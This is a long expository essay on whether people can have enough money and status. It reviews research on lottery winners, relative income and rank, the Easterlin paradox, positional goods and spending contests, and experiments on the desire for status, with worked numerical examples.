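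In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners with matched controls. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect did not noticeably fade over more than a decade. This is good evidence against the idea that people always get used to having more money. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Income is also more strongly correlated with life satisfaction than with feelings, and the lottery results suggest that this difference is probably not just due to which people become rich.

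Cash-transfer experiments give money to randomly chosen people, most of whom have little. Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies from low- and middle-income countries and found a small average improvement in wellbeing and mental health, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Results in rich countries are mixed. In *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), Sarah Miller and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. Their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second, even though the payments continued. In *How Effective Is (More) Money?* (2022), Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues found that one-off payments of $500 or $2,000 to poor Americans raised their spending but not their reported wellbeing, perhaps because the money drew their attention to needs it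 was too small to meet. But in a German trial reported in 2025, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years became more satisfied with their lives, while working about as much as the control group.

The disappointing American results are weak evidence of satiation, because they came from people with many unmet needs. If the payments had failed because people already had enough money, they should have helped the poor most reliably.

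Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn's *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (2022) reports the experiment closest to a test of satiation. They gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries and nothing to another 100. The recipients became happier, and those in poorer countries gained three times as much as those in richer ones. The benefit was detectable up to household incomes of about $123,000, well above the old plateau. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, the effect should shrink at high incomes, where $10,000 is a small percentage, so a trial of this size can't distinguish a tiny benefit from none. Testing people with incomes of $5 million a year would require giving each of them millions of dollars, which no experimenter has done.

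## How other people's incomes change the value of one's own

A person with a high income can buy more and also has more money than most other people. Surveys that find richer people happier therefore leave it unclear whether they benefit from what they can buy or from having more than others. If only having more than others matters, everyone could keep wanting more money even though society became no happier as it grew richer.

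### Three formulas for wellbeing

Let y be a person's income and ȳ the average income of their reference group, the people with whom they compare themselves. The group has n members, and i is the person's place in it counted from the bottom. The simplest version of each view is then:

own income: wellbeing = log y

relative income: wellbeing = log(y / ȳ)

rank: wellbeing = (i − 1) / (n − 1)

The rank formula gives the lowest earner a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1. Suppose five colleagues earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $100,000, an average of $50,000. The table tracks the woman who earns $60,000, with incomes in thousands of dollars.

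| Formula | Today | Everyone's income doubles | Only hers doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | 4.09 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| Relative income | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Rank | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A raise for everyone benefits her only under the first formula. A raise for her alone benefits her under all three, but it leaves colleagues worse off under the last two. She gains 0.25 in rank by overtaking the top earner, who loses the same amount. Her raise also lifts the average income to $62,000, which lowers each colleague's relative income score by 0.22. Together, the four of them lose more than the 0.48 she gains on that score.

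On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rank in a group is always one half, however rich its members become. Anyone below the top can gain rank by overtaking someone, but the person overtaken loses rank, so the group as a whole doesn't gain. The top earner can't rise any further unless they start comparing themselves with richer people.

A person's relative income can change while their rank stays the same. If the top earner's pay rises from $100,000 to $1 million, the average rises to $230,000 and the woman's relative income score falls from 0.18 to −1.34. Her rank doesn't change, because the same person is still ahead of her.

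### Rank against income in Britain

In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) tested the formulas on about 12,000 British adults, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 in seven yearly surveys between 1997 and 2004. The researchers adjusted household income for family size and regional living costs, and controlled for factors such as age, health and employment.

Rank and the logarithm of income each predicted satisfaction when taken separately. When both were in the same equation, moving from the lowest rank to the highest was associated with 0.30 standard deviations more satisfaction, and the coefficient on income was almost exactly zero.

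This is weaker evidence for rank than it sounds. In any one year, people with higher incomes also rank higher in the whole sample, so the test mostly compares two curves relating the same incomes to satisfaction. The curves fit about equally well. With the other factors included, rank explained 8.38 percent of the variation in satisfaction and the logarithm of income 8.26 percent.

Ranking people within smaller groups is a better test, because two people with the same income can then have different ranks. Boyce and colleagues grouped people by region, by age, and by sex and education together. In each case, rank predicted satisfaction better than either income or the group's average income. But rank within these groups predicted satisfaction hardly any better than rank in the whole country, so the results don't show whom people compare themselves with.

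When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people over time, rank still predicted life satisfaction better than income did, but its coefficient fell to 0.06, a fifth of the earlier figure.

Even if people never get enough rank, their concern for it can still make each extra dollar matter less to richer people, which looks like satiation. Incomes bunch together at the lower end, so a small raise there moves someone past many people, while a high earner needs a large raise to overtake anyone. Among the five colleagues, an extra $10,000 brings the lowest earner level with the next one up, but the woman on $60,000 needs another $40,000 to catch the person above her.

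Boyce and colleagues also found that the model fitted best when each person above counted 1.75 times as much as each person below:

felt rank = number below / (number below + 1.75 × number above).

The woman with three colleagues below her and one above scores 0.63 on this formula instead of 0.75, and the person in the middle scores 0.36 instead of 0.5. If people do compare themselves more with those above them than with those below, most will feel that they are doing worse than they are.

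### Richer neighbours

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched American survey answers to average earnings in respondents' areas. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. The association was strongest among people who socialised with their neighbours, which is expected if people compare their incomes with those around them and is hard to explain by local prices alone.

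Other evidence on neighbours is less consistent. In *Economic Satisfaction and Income Rank in Small Neighbourhoods* (2009), Andrew Clark and colleagues divided Denmark into about 9,000 neighbourhoods, far smaller than Luttmer's areas. At a given income, people were more satisfied with their finances when their neighbours were richer, but also when they ranked higher among those neighbours. A rich neighbourhood may have better schools and less crime, and these benefits can outweigh the dissatisfaction of earning less than one's neighbours.

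People also choose where to live, so a windfall to the neighbours is a cleaner test of how their income affects one's own happiness. Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied a Dutch lottery that awards prizes by postcode and found that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. Perhaps people mind a neighbour's luck less than a neighbour's salary, which they can take as a judgement of their own worth.

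### Finding out what colleagues earn

In 2008 a Californian newspaper put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. *Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment using the website at three University of California campuses. The researchers emailed a random selection of employees to tell them about the site and surveyed all employees a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from about 19 percent to nearly 50 percent. At the campus where the researchers asked what people had looked up, most of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

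Satisfaction fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job. The share who said they were very likely to look for a new job was 4.3 percentage points, or a fifth, higher than among similar employees who got no email. Most of the harm fell on the lowest-paid quarter. Employees above the median were no more satisfied than before.

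These figures understate the effect on people who looked, because the email led only about 28 in 100 recipients to use the site. If the other recipients were unaffected, satisfaction fell about 3.6 times as much among low-paid employees who looked. But those employees may have cared more than most about relative pay, so the larger figure probably doesn't apply to everyone.

Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and the email about the pay website made people slightly less likely to answer. To check why, Card and colleagues sent some employees a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. The second email lowered the response rate by about as much, which suggests that the nuisance of an extra email put people off, rather than bad news about pay.

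The results don't establish that comparison satiates. If being behind hurts and being ahead brings no pleasure, an employee who reaches the median has no further reason to compete. But well-paid employees may already have known that they were well paid, and so learned little from the website. When Card and colleagues compared professors with others across the whole campus instead of within their department, those above the median did become more satisfied. Even if comparison did satiate at the median, everyone couldn't reach that point together, because half of any group is always below it.

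A larger version of the experiment happened by accident in Norway, where tax records had long been public but became easy to search online in 2001. Anyone could then look up a neighbour's income at home. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) compared surveys from before and after the change, covering 1985 to 2013. It found that transparency widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. About 22 percent of the happiness gap after the change (29/129) therefore depended on incomes being easy to see.

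The money hadn't changed, so it can't account for the wider gap. People could see how they ranked and expect others to know it too. A rich person whose neighbours look up their income may get more respect, so the Norwegian result may be partly about status rather than private comparison. According to the American Economic Association, Norwegians have been able to find out who searched for their records since 2014, which may discourage idle curiosity.

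### When someone else's raise is good news

Other people's success can also make a person happier. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this effect in 1973 to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane starts to move, drivers who are still stuck feel better because they expect to move soon. If their lane stays still, they become angry.

Card and colleagues set out the same idea for salaries. An employee who finds that longer-serving colleagues earn $10,000 more may conclude that there is room to grow, while one already at the top may conclude that no more raises are coming. If so, the website should have pleased low earners and disappointed high earners. Card told the radio programme Marketplace (2010) that they found "absolutely no evidence of that".

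People do seem to take others' higher incomes as good news in less settled economies. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found that Russians were more satisfied with life when people with similar qualifications and jobs earned more. Russia's economy was changing fast in the 1990s, so a similar person's income was a useful clue to what one might soon earn. University staff on established pay scales learn much less about their future from a colleague's salary.

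The California experiment also measured feelings within days, enough time to feel slighted but not to get a raise. Both effects may well operate in the same person, with hope fading if the raise doesn't come.

### The Easterlin paradox

Economic growth is the largest-scale test of whether the value of people's income depends on what others earn, because it raises most people's incomes together. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defines the paradox as a conflict between two findings. At any one time, richer people and countries are happier, but over the long run, countries whose incomes grow faster don't become happier significantly faster.

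A formula that mixes own income and comparison shows how both could be true:

wellbeing = a × log y − b × log ȳ.

Average income ȳ is the same for two people in the same country, so the difference between them depends only on a. When everyone's income grows by the same proportion, both terms change and the effect is a − b. If doubling one person's income adds 0.3 points, doubling everyone's adds 0.15 when b is half of a and nothing when b equals a.

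*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) estimated both effects using answers to Gallup's ladder question from 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Within a country, people with twice the household income scored about 0.3 points higher on average, and the difference was similar in poor and rich countries.

To estimate the effect of growth, they followed about a hundred countries that had at least ten years of data. The table converts their estimates into points per doubling of national income per head. The estimates in the second column control for unemployment, health and other characteristics of the population, along with five social conditions: social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption.

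| Countries | Points per doubling | With other conditions held constant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Low income | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Lower-middle income | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Upper-middle income | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| High income | 0.84, not significant | 0.19, not significant |

In the world as a whole, growth was associated with rising wellbeing, contrary to the paradox. In rich countries the link was not statistically significant, but the margin of error on the second estimate for those countries ranges from roughly −0.4 to 0.8, which includes both no effect and the full 0.3 points found between individuals. Oparina and colleagues describe their estimates for rich countries as imprecise.

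The second column can also understate the benefit of growth. If a richer country spends some of its money on hospitals and people live longer as a result, holding life expectancy constant removes that gain from the estimate. But if better health causes growth, leaving life expectancy out overstates the effect of income. The Gallup data can't show whether growth improves health or the reverse.

### Trends and booms

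O'Connor's main complaint is that such studies treat booms as long-run growth. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so it rises and falls with income over a few years even if the two are unrelated over several decades. Eleven years may not cover a full economic cycle. Surveys in several formerly communist countries began after the economic collapse of the early 1990s and recorded only the recovery, so they overstate how much growth benefited happiness.

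O'Connor also rejects the common belief that economic growth makes people happier until their country reaches some threshold. That belief comes mostly from comparing rich and poor people at a single point in time, as in the dispute over the $75,000 plateau. In Nigeria, income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. In a 2022 study of up to 123 countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found no significant long-run link between growth and happiness in either richer or poorer countries.

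According to O'Connor, even the largest effect in that study implies that an extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. The effect seems small mainly because incomes take so long to double. A century of the extra growth would make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so the estimate is about 0.7 points per doubling of income, more than twice the gap that Oparina and colleagues found between individuals.

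Long-run studies also have trouble detecting an effect of ordinary size. Suppose one country grows by 2 percent a year for twenty years and another by 3 percent. If doubling income adds 0.3 points, the faster country should end up only 0.08 points further ahead. A change of survey can easily have a larger effect than that. The average American answer rose by half a point between 2005 and 2006, when the data switched from one Gallup survey to another. Clark and Senik (2010), in *Will GDP Growth Increase Happiness in Developing Countries?*, describe the dispute as essentially about whether the link is "too small to matter", and the long-run data aren't precise enough to settle that.

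### Tougher graders

Another possibility is that people did become happier but the surveys didn't show it. The top of the ladder stands for the best possible life, and people's idea of that life may improve as their country gets richer. Someone could then still choose step 7 even though their life is better than it was in 1959.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, looked for this rescaling in American polls from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate their lives at the time and five years earlier. In 1959 the average rating of present life was 6.58. In 1964 people rated their present lives at 6.81 on average, but their lives five years earlier at 5.92. Prati and Senik interpret most of the 0.66-point difference between the two ratings of 1959 as evidence of rescaling.

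Part of the difference comes from faulty memory. When they asked Americans to recall an answer from two weeks before, too recently for the scale to have changed much, people remembered it as 0.12 lower than it was. Subtracting this leaves a shift of 0.54, so an answer of 6.81 in 1964 was worth about 7.35 on the 1959 ladder. Prati and Senik repeated the calculation for each five-year period and linked the results. If the whole scale moved upward, wellbeing roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008. If the bottom stayed fixed and the top stretched, wellbeing rose to two and a half times its 1959 level, which would put the average American of 2008 at 17.2 on the original 10-point ladder.

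It's hard to know what a life rated 17.2 would be like, and small errors accumulate over nine links, though the trend still rises when Prati and Senik make the memory error five times larger. A more serious problem is that comparison and rising aspirations predict the same answers. People may be judging their old car and small flat by today's standards rather than remembering how they felt. Prati and Senik acknowledge that their data can't separate a change in the scale from a change in actual satisfaction.

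The best reason to take rescaling seriously comes from Ukraine, where people reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Figures corrected for rescaling show a large fall, which is much easier to believe. Rescaling could also affect the studies of rank, since people who know they earn less than others may report lower satisfaction without feeling any worse. Boyce and colleagues considered this hard to rule out, though they pointed to brain responses to other people's pay as evidence that the feelings are real.

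### Why comparison isn't the only explanation

Comparison accounts well for a flat trend in happiness, but less well for differences between countries. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, rich and poor countries should be about equally happy, but in the Gallup data average wellbeing was 4.5 in low-income countries and 6.7 in high-income ones. People may compare themselves with foreigners too, or rich countries may have other advantages. Easterlin favoured the second explanation. The countries of north-western Europe industrialised first and were also the first to build welfare states, so their wealth and happiness could go together without one causing the other.

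People may also compare their incomes with their own past. According to the theory of adaptation, someone who gets a raise soon treats the new income as normal and is no happier than before, whatever the neighbours earn. If people compare themselves with others instead, someone who gets richer alone should keep the benefit. The Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied with their lives many years later, which fits comparison with others better than complete adaptation. It also fits the view that money is useful in itself, because winners can buy more as well as being richer relative to their neighbours.

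Growth can also do harm that offsets its benefits. O'Connor describes evidence that happiness is more likely to rise with growth where inequality isn't increasing and people's trust in one another isn't declining. In China, rising unemployment and cuts to welfare seem to have cancelled much of the benefit of extraordinary growth. Governments could make growth more beneficial by preventing such side effects if these explain the paradox, but not if rank explains it, because no policy can raise the average rank.

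The side effects of economic growth could keep people chasing money even without rivalry. According to defensive growth theory, growth damages things people used to enjoy for free, so they work and spend more to replace them. For example, a family might pay for a private garden after developers build on the local park. The family then needs a higher income just to be as well off as before, even if it doesn't compare its income with its neighbours'.

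## Goods whose value depends on others having less

A positional good loses some of its value when other people get one as good or better, so a society can't give everyone the benefit by producing more. The pleasure of sitting in a private garden isn't positional, because it stays the same when the neighbours have gardens too.

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described how rich people bought costly clothes and gave lavish parties to show others they could afford them. He called this conspicuous consumption. The spending had to be wasteful, because a sensible purchase is weak evidence of the buyer's wealth. Veblen thought that people might one day have enough for comfort, but that no general rise in wealth could satisfy a wish to have more than everyone else.

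Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) and applied it to more than goods bought to show off. Economic growth can supply more washing machines, but not more top jobs or secluded cottages. He compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the economist Robert Frank argued that such competition leads people to spend too much on positional goods and too little on other things, such as safety at work.

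Some positional goods are scarce by nature, like the only house with a view of the bay. The owner would enjoy the view just as much if other people had one, so others matter mainly because they can outbid a buyer. Someone who gets the house may well be satisfied, and their payment isn't lost, because it goes to the seller.

Places at the best-known university are scarce because only one university can hold that rank, however many a country builds. If applicants all study harder merely to outdo one another, the same number get in and every applicant has lost the extra hours.

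The maker of a luxury watch could easily produce more, but the watch is valuable as a signal of wealth only while most people can't afford it.

### A contest with numbers

Suppose everyone in a group has an income of 100. Each person spends x on a positional good, such as a car, and the rest on things they would enjoy equally whatever other people had. Their utility is

ln(100 − x) + 0.25 ln(x / others' average),

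where ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is positive for people who spend more than the others and negative for people who spend less. One more unit spent on the car costs 1/(100 − x) in the first term and adds 0.25/x in the second. The best choice makes these equal, so

x = 0.25 × (100 − x), which gives x = 20.

Everyone does the same calculation and spends a fifth of their income on a car. Every car is then average, so the comparison term is zero and everyone is left with ln 80, or 4.38. If they had all spent next to nothing on cars, they would have had almost ln 100, or 4.61.

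| | Others spend 10 | Others spend 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from spending 10 | 4.50 | 4.33 |
| Utility from spending 20 | 4.56 | 4.38 |

Each person does better by spending 20 than 10, whatever the others do, yet everyone would be better off if they all spent 10 than if they all spent 20. An agreement to spend 10 would be hard to keep because each person could gain by breaking it.

Nobody in this example has an unlimited desire for cars, and spending on them settles at a finite level. If the weight on comparison were 1 instead of 0.25, people would spend 50 on cars. They would keep some money for other things however large the weight was.

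Even people with more modest wants can end up spending more in the same way. Suppose they get no pleasure from being ahead and only mind being behind. If everyone in a group of ten spends 5, they can all stay there. But if one member is an enthusiast who spends 20 regardless, each of the other nine sees the rest of the group spending 6.7 on average. When they match it, that average rises to 8.1, and they keep adjusting until they approach 20 as well.

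Sara Solnick, an economist who surveys people about positional goods, found that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", according to the University of Vermont. That ambition is limited, but two neighbours can't both achieve it. If each tries to spend 5 percent more than the other, they will stop only when one decides it isn't worth the money.

The formula illustrates the logic of the contest, but people may not compare themselves with a simple average. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026) tested several models on groups of people making repeated choices in a laboratory, and the model based on the average made no meaningful predictions there.

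### What makes the spending climb

Rising incomes are enough to raise positional spending. In the example, people spend a fifth of their income on cars, so if incomes double from 100 to 200, spending on cars doubles from 20 to 40. Everyone is better off, because they have 160 left for other things instead of 80, but they still spend a fifth of their income on the contest.

Spending also rises when a good becomes more visible. If people start posting pictures of their cars online and this increases the weight on comparison from 0.25 to 0.5, each person spends 33 instead of 20.

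When the number of places is fixed, new entrants can raise total spending even as each applicant spends less. Suppose a single university place is worth 100 to every applicant, and each applicant's chance of getting it equals their share of the total spent on tutoring. Two applicants will spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Ten applicants will spend only 9 each, because each has a smaller chance, but together they will spend 90, nearly the whole value of the place.

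With the logarithmic formula, a person spends 20 whatever the others spend, so a rich newcomer wouldn't change anyone's behaviour. Other models allow one person's spending to affect another's. *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed* (2025), a paper about digital collectibles, uses a model in which people care at least as much about those above them as about those below. Under some conditions in this model, each person's best level of visible spending rises when others spend more.

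### Which goods people want more of than others

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds. In one they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, and prices would be the same in both. About half chose the lower income.

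In the answers, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least positional, according to the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Mea Culpa*. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. This fits Frank's argument, since people who compete over cars but not over safety will tend to spend too much on cars and too little on safety.

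Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France with mostly similar results. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. They chose between having €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, and having €4,000 while others had €6,000. Only 32.8 percent chose the lower income, although it meant giving up a quarter of their money, compared with half in the American survey. But the Germans could also say they had no preference, so their share isn't directly comparable with the American one.

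The German respondents gave the positional answer less often for leisure (25.3 percent) and debt (16.4 percent). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to give positional answers on everything except debt, which suggests that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

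These surveys can make goods seem more neatly divided into positional and non-positional than they are. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* found that people also care about having more vacation and insurance than others, and about the absolute quality of their cars and houses. A larger house provides more space as well as more status, so a family that buys one isn't necessarily competing with anyone.

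### Platinum cards

A hypothetical choice involves no real money, and a real purchase is hard to interpret because someone who buys a Ferrari may just love fast cars. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) separated status from usefulness with help from an Indonesian bank, where only a tenth of credit card customers qualified for the platinum card.

A bank phoned holders of its gold card and offered them the platinum card's credit limit and benefits for about $26 a year. Some were offered the platinum card itself, and others were offered the same benefits on a card that looked like their gold one. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered the gold lookalike. When researchers surveyed people who had turned down the lookalike, only 1 percent doubted that its benefits would match the platinum card's.

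So some people will pay for a status symbol as such, though not necessarily much. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated very roughly that the average customer valued the status at $15.50 a year, and almost four in five turned down the platinum card.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to escalation. The bank offered existing platinum customers a "diamond" card, which cost slightly more and otherwise differed only in its design and in who could get it. About 22 percent said they would take it, compared with 41 percent of customers who also heard that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum. A fashion cycle would work this way, with richer buyers moving on to a new symbol when poorer buyers get the old one.

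However, the experiment reached only 93 customers, and a gap that large could have arisen by chance about 7 times in 100. The callers also told the second group that banks were now giving platinum cards "to nearly anyone", which sounds like a sales pitch for the diamond card.

### When the neighbours win the lottery

The Dutch postcode lottery changed what winners' neighbours bought, but didn't make them less happy. The weekly prizes are cash and a new BMW, according to *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2011). In an earlier version of the paper, quoted by the economist Chris Blattman, having a winner next door raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost 7 percentage points. Most of the winners no longer had the BMW after six months, and a reader of Blattman's blog wondered whether the neighbours had bought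 it from them.

That explanation wouldn't account for what happened in Canada, where the prizes were money. Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2018), in *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, matched lottery winners in one province with bankruptcies in the same postal code, typically an area of 13 households. About every 33 prizes equal to a year's median income led to one more bankruptcy among the neighbours over three years. Where the prize was larger, bankrupt neighbours' houses and cars were worth more, but their less visible possessions, such as furniture, were not. They also held more risky investments, which neighbours can't see, so showing off may not be the whole explanation.

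Gulbrandsen (2023), in *Peer Effects and Debt Accumulation*, found a milder effect in Norway. Households living within ten houses of a lottery winner increased their debt by 2.6 percent of the prize on average, apparently to pay for extra spending. The effect tended to be stronger among people who had lived in the street longer and among those in houses rather than apartment buildings. Gulbrandsen doesn't claim to know the mechanism, and neighbours may partly be copying a useful purchase, such as a heat pump, rather than competing.

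The Norwegian neighbours' debt was still higher up to five years later, but their response was far smaller than the prize that prompted it. This is what one would expect if the competition settles at a somewhat higher level rather than escalating without end.

### Choosing another ladder

The main objection to the theory is that people can seek status in different areas. A mediocre lawyer may be the best cellist in town. Suppose one colleague earns more and another runs faster. In each area, one scores 1 and the other 0, so the average is still one half. But if each gives 80 percent of the weight to the area where they lead, both feel that they score 0.8, and neither has had to spend anything.

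People seem to choose, to some extent, the groups in which they compete for status. The economist Katsunori Yamada cites a 2022 study by Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia which found that people are more likely to move to areas with lower average incomes. Success in one part of life may also reduce the need to show off in another. In an online experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, people who had first written about something they were proud of were willing to pay less for a luxury clothing voucher than people who had summarised a film.

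People can compete for status in new hierarchies too, however. *People who show off luxury vacations are viewed as warmer* (Dolan, 2025) reports that expensive holidays signal wealth and status just as luxury goods do, and also make the spender seem nicer. Someone who gives up luxury watches for expensive holidays may save nothing. Moral opinions can also become a mark of distinction, according to Luxury Tribune's *When moral expression becomes the new luxury signal*, though they needn't cost money.

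Frank argues in *Are Positional Externalities Different?* that positional spending imposes real economic costs on people who are "ill-equipped to avoid them". His usual example is housing. Where the best schools are in the most expensive neighbourhoods, even parents who don't care what their house looks like have to bid against other parents or send their children to a worse school.

Frank had also pointed out in 1985 that someone can be the star of a small firm only if others are willing to work there at a lower rank, and those others can leave. He argued that high-ranking employees in effect pay them to stay by accepting less than their own work is worth.

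The objection therefore applies well to watches and credit cards, which people want mainly for esteem they can get in other ways, but poorly to places at good schools, because a parent can't replace a school place with esteem from another pursuit.

### What a tax would reveal

Frank proposes taxing positional spending the way governments charge factories for pollution. Suppose the government in the example doubles the price of cars with a tax and returns the revenue to everyone equally. Each person's spending on cars, before tax, falls from 20 to 11.1, leaving 88.9 for other things instead of 80. Everyone is better off because they have more to spend on other things and still have the same relative position.

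Now suppose people like cars but don't compare themselves with anyone, with utility ln(100 − x) + 0.25 ln x. They also spend 20 before the tax and 11.1 after it, but the tax leaves them worse off because they have given up cars they enjoyed. People buy the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't tell from sales figures alone whether people are competing. They would have to measure wellbeing and check that people hadn't started competing over some untaxed good instead.

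The effect would be hard to detect. Having 88.9 to spend instead of 80 is an 11 percent gain. If happiness rises by about 1.2 points out of 100 for each doubling of income, as in the American data, that gain would raise it by about 0.2 points.

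## Whether the desire for status can be satisfied

People buy luxury watches and platinum cards largely to win respect. If their desire for status has a limit, those who reach it would have less reason to keep competing for such goods.

### Respect, power, wealth and belonging

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, explain that people give status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their goals. For example, a colleague who is good at public speaking gets respect from people who want advice on a speech.

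Power is the ability to influence people by controlling resources or punishing them, so it works even on the unwilling. A supervisor who got the job through a relative has power, but perhaps no status among the staff. Belonging means being liked and accepted, and people can like and accept someone without wanting their advice. Wealth can bring status, but only among people who have less money and are impressed by it. In a university research group studied in 1954, status depended largely on technical skill and not at all on income.

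Rank is different again. Five colleagues can all respect one another highly, but only one of them can come first.

### Four tests of a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues set four criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying the motive must affect people's long-term wellbeing and health, and it must drive a wide range of thoughts, feelings and actions. It must not derive from another motive, and it must appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

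In a 2012 project, people's status among their friends, colleagues or neighbours predicted their wellbeing. Someone one standard deviation higher in status was on average 0.45 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. This is far stronger than the correlation of 0.17 between income and life satisfaction in Killingsworth's data, although good moods may inflate the link by leading people to overrate both their status and their lives. The same project followed business students into their first jobs and found that their happiness rose or fell with their status.

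On the second, the review found that people watch closely for signs of rank, prefer groups that give them higher status, and react strongly when they might lose it. According to *The Pursuit of Status in Social Groups*, people in face-to-face groups compete for status by trying to appear more useful to the group, rather than by bullying. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that those who felt respected were happier in every region, though one of its two questions about respect asked instead whether people felt proud of something.

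The third criterion is the hardest to meet. Status still predicted wellbeing after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, so the desire for it is probably more than a wish to be liked. But the review closely examined only one alternative explanation, belonging. Respected people also get privileges, help and a say in decisions. Markus and Ridgeway (2022) observe in *The significance of status* that people look to others for their sense of worth and also depend on them for what they want and need. Status may therefore be partly a means, as money is, and whether people can have enough of it would then depend on what they want it for.

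Experiments haven't fully separated the desire for status from the desire for its benefits. In the 2012 project, people who imagined meeting someone with little respect, admiration or influence felt higher in status by comparison and reported greater wellbeing. But influence is useful, so the imagined meeting mixed status with one of its benefits. *Status and subjective well-being* reports two further experiments in which status affected wellbeing. *Status as a Valued Resource* (2004) provides better evidence that people value status for its own sake. Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler had people play a game for money, and players gave up some of their chance of winning it to improve their chance of getting a "winner" tag and a round of applause, neither of which was worth any money.

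People sometimes pursue status to meet other needs. PsyPost's *New psychology study links relationship insecurity to the pursuit of wealth* describes experiments in which people wanted high-status cars and houses more after researchers made them anxious about their relationships. Reassurance might therefore reduce the desire. *Social status part 2/2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people have no innate drive to lead, but seek influence because they have innate drives to feel admired and to feel feared.

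A fundamental motive can still be one that people satisfy. Hunger meets all four criteria, and a meal ends it.

### Respect, or more respect than others

Everyone in a group could have enough respect if each person wants a certain level of it, but not if each wants more than the others get. *Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested which of these people want, using 226 students in groups of five. Each student saw invented ratings, supposedly from their group, that put their own status at 4 or 6 out of 7 and the other members' average at 4 or 6.

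Students felt better when their own rating was higher and when the others' ratings were lower. Those in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Being the only one with a 6 felt better than sharing it, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

However, the students believed that the ratings would help decide who led the next exercise, so anyone who wanted to lead had a practical reason to care about the others' scores. A 6 was no advantage in a group full of 6s. An experiment with only respect at stake would be more convincing.

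In a second study, 715 people chose between imaginary groups. In one version they could have a status of 5 while others averaged 6, or a status of 4.5 while others averaged 4. A simple formula shows what the choice implies:

value = own status / (others' average status)^γ.

If γ is 0, only a person's own level matters, and if γ is 1, only the ratio matters. The two groups are equally attractive when

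γ = ln(5 / 4.5) / ln(6 / 4) = 0.26,

so anyone who prefers the second group must have a γ above 0.26. Anderson and Hildreth varied the numbers and found that people tended to prefer the group in which they ranked above others, even at the cost of a lower level. People have little practice at picturing half a point of respect, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than any exact weight.

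### What happens to the desire after success

The psychologist Abraham Maslow counted prestige among the basic needs in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943), and held that "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want". He guessed that the average citizen had met 85 percent of their bodily needs but only 40 percent of their need for esteem, though he admitted the figures were arbitrary. On his view, most people pursue status because they still lack enough of it, and those who have plenty should care less about it. If the desire for status has no limit, they should want it as much as before, or more.

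In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) found across five studies, with more than 6,000 people in total, that people with higher status in their groups wanted high status more than those with lower status did. People randomly assigned to a high-status position also wanted it more, so differences in personality can't explain the result. The researchers attributed part of the effect to people with status being more confident that they could get it or keep it.

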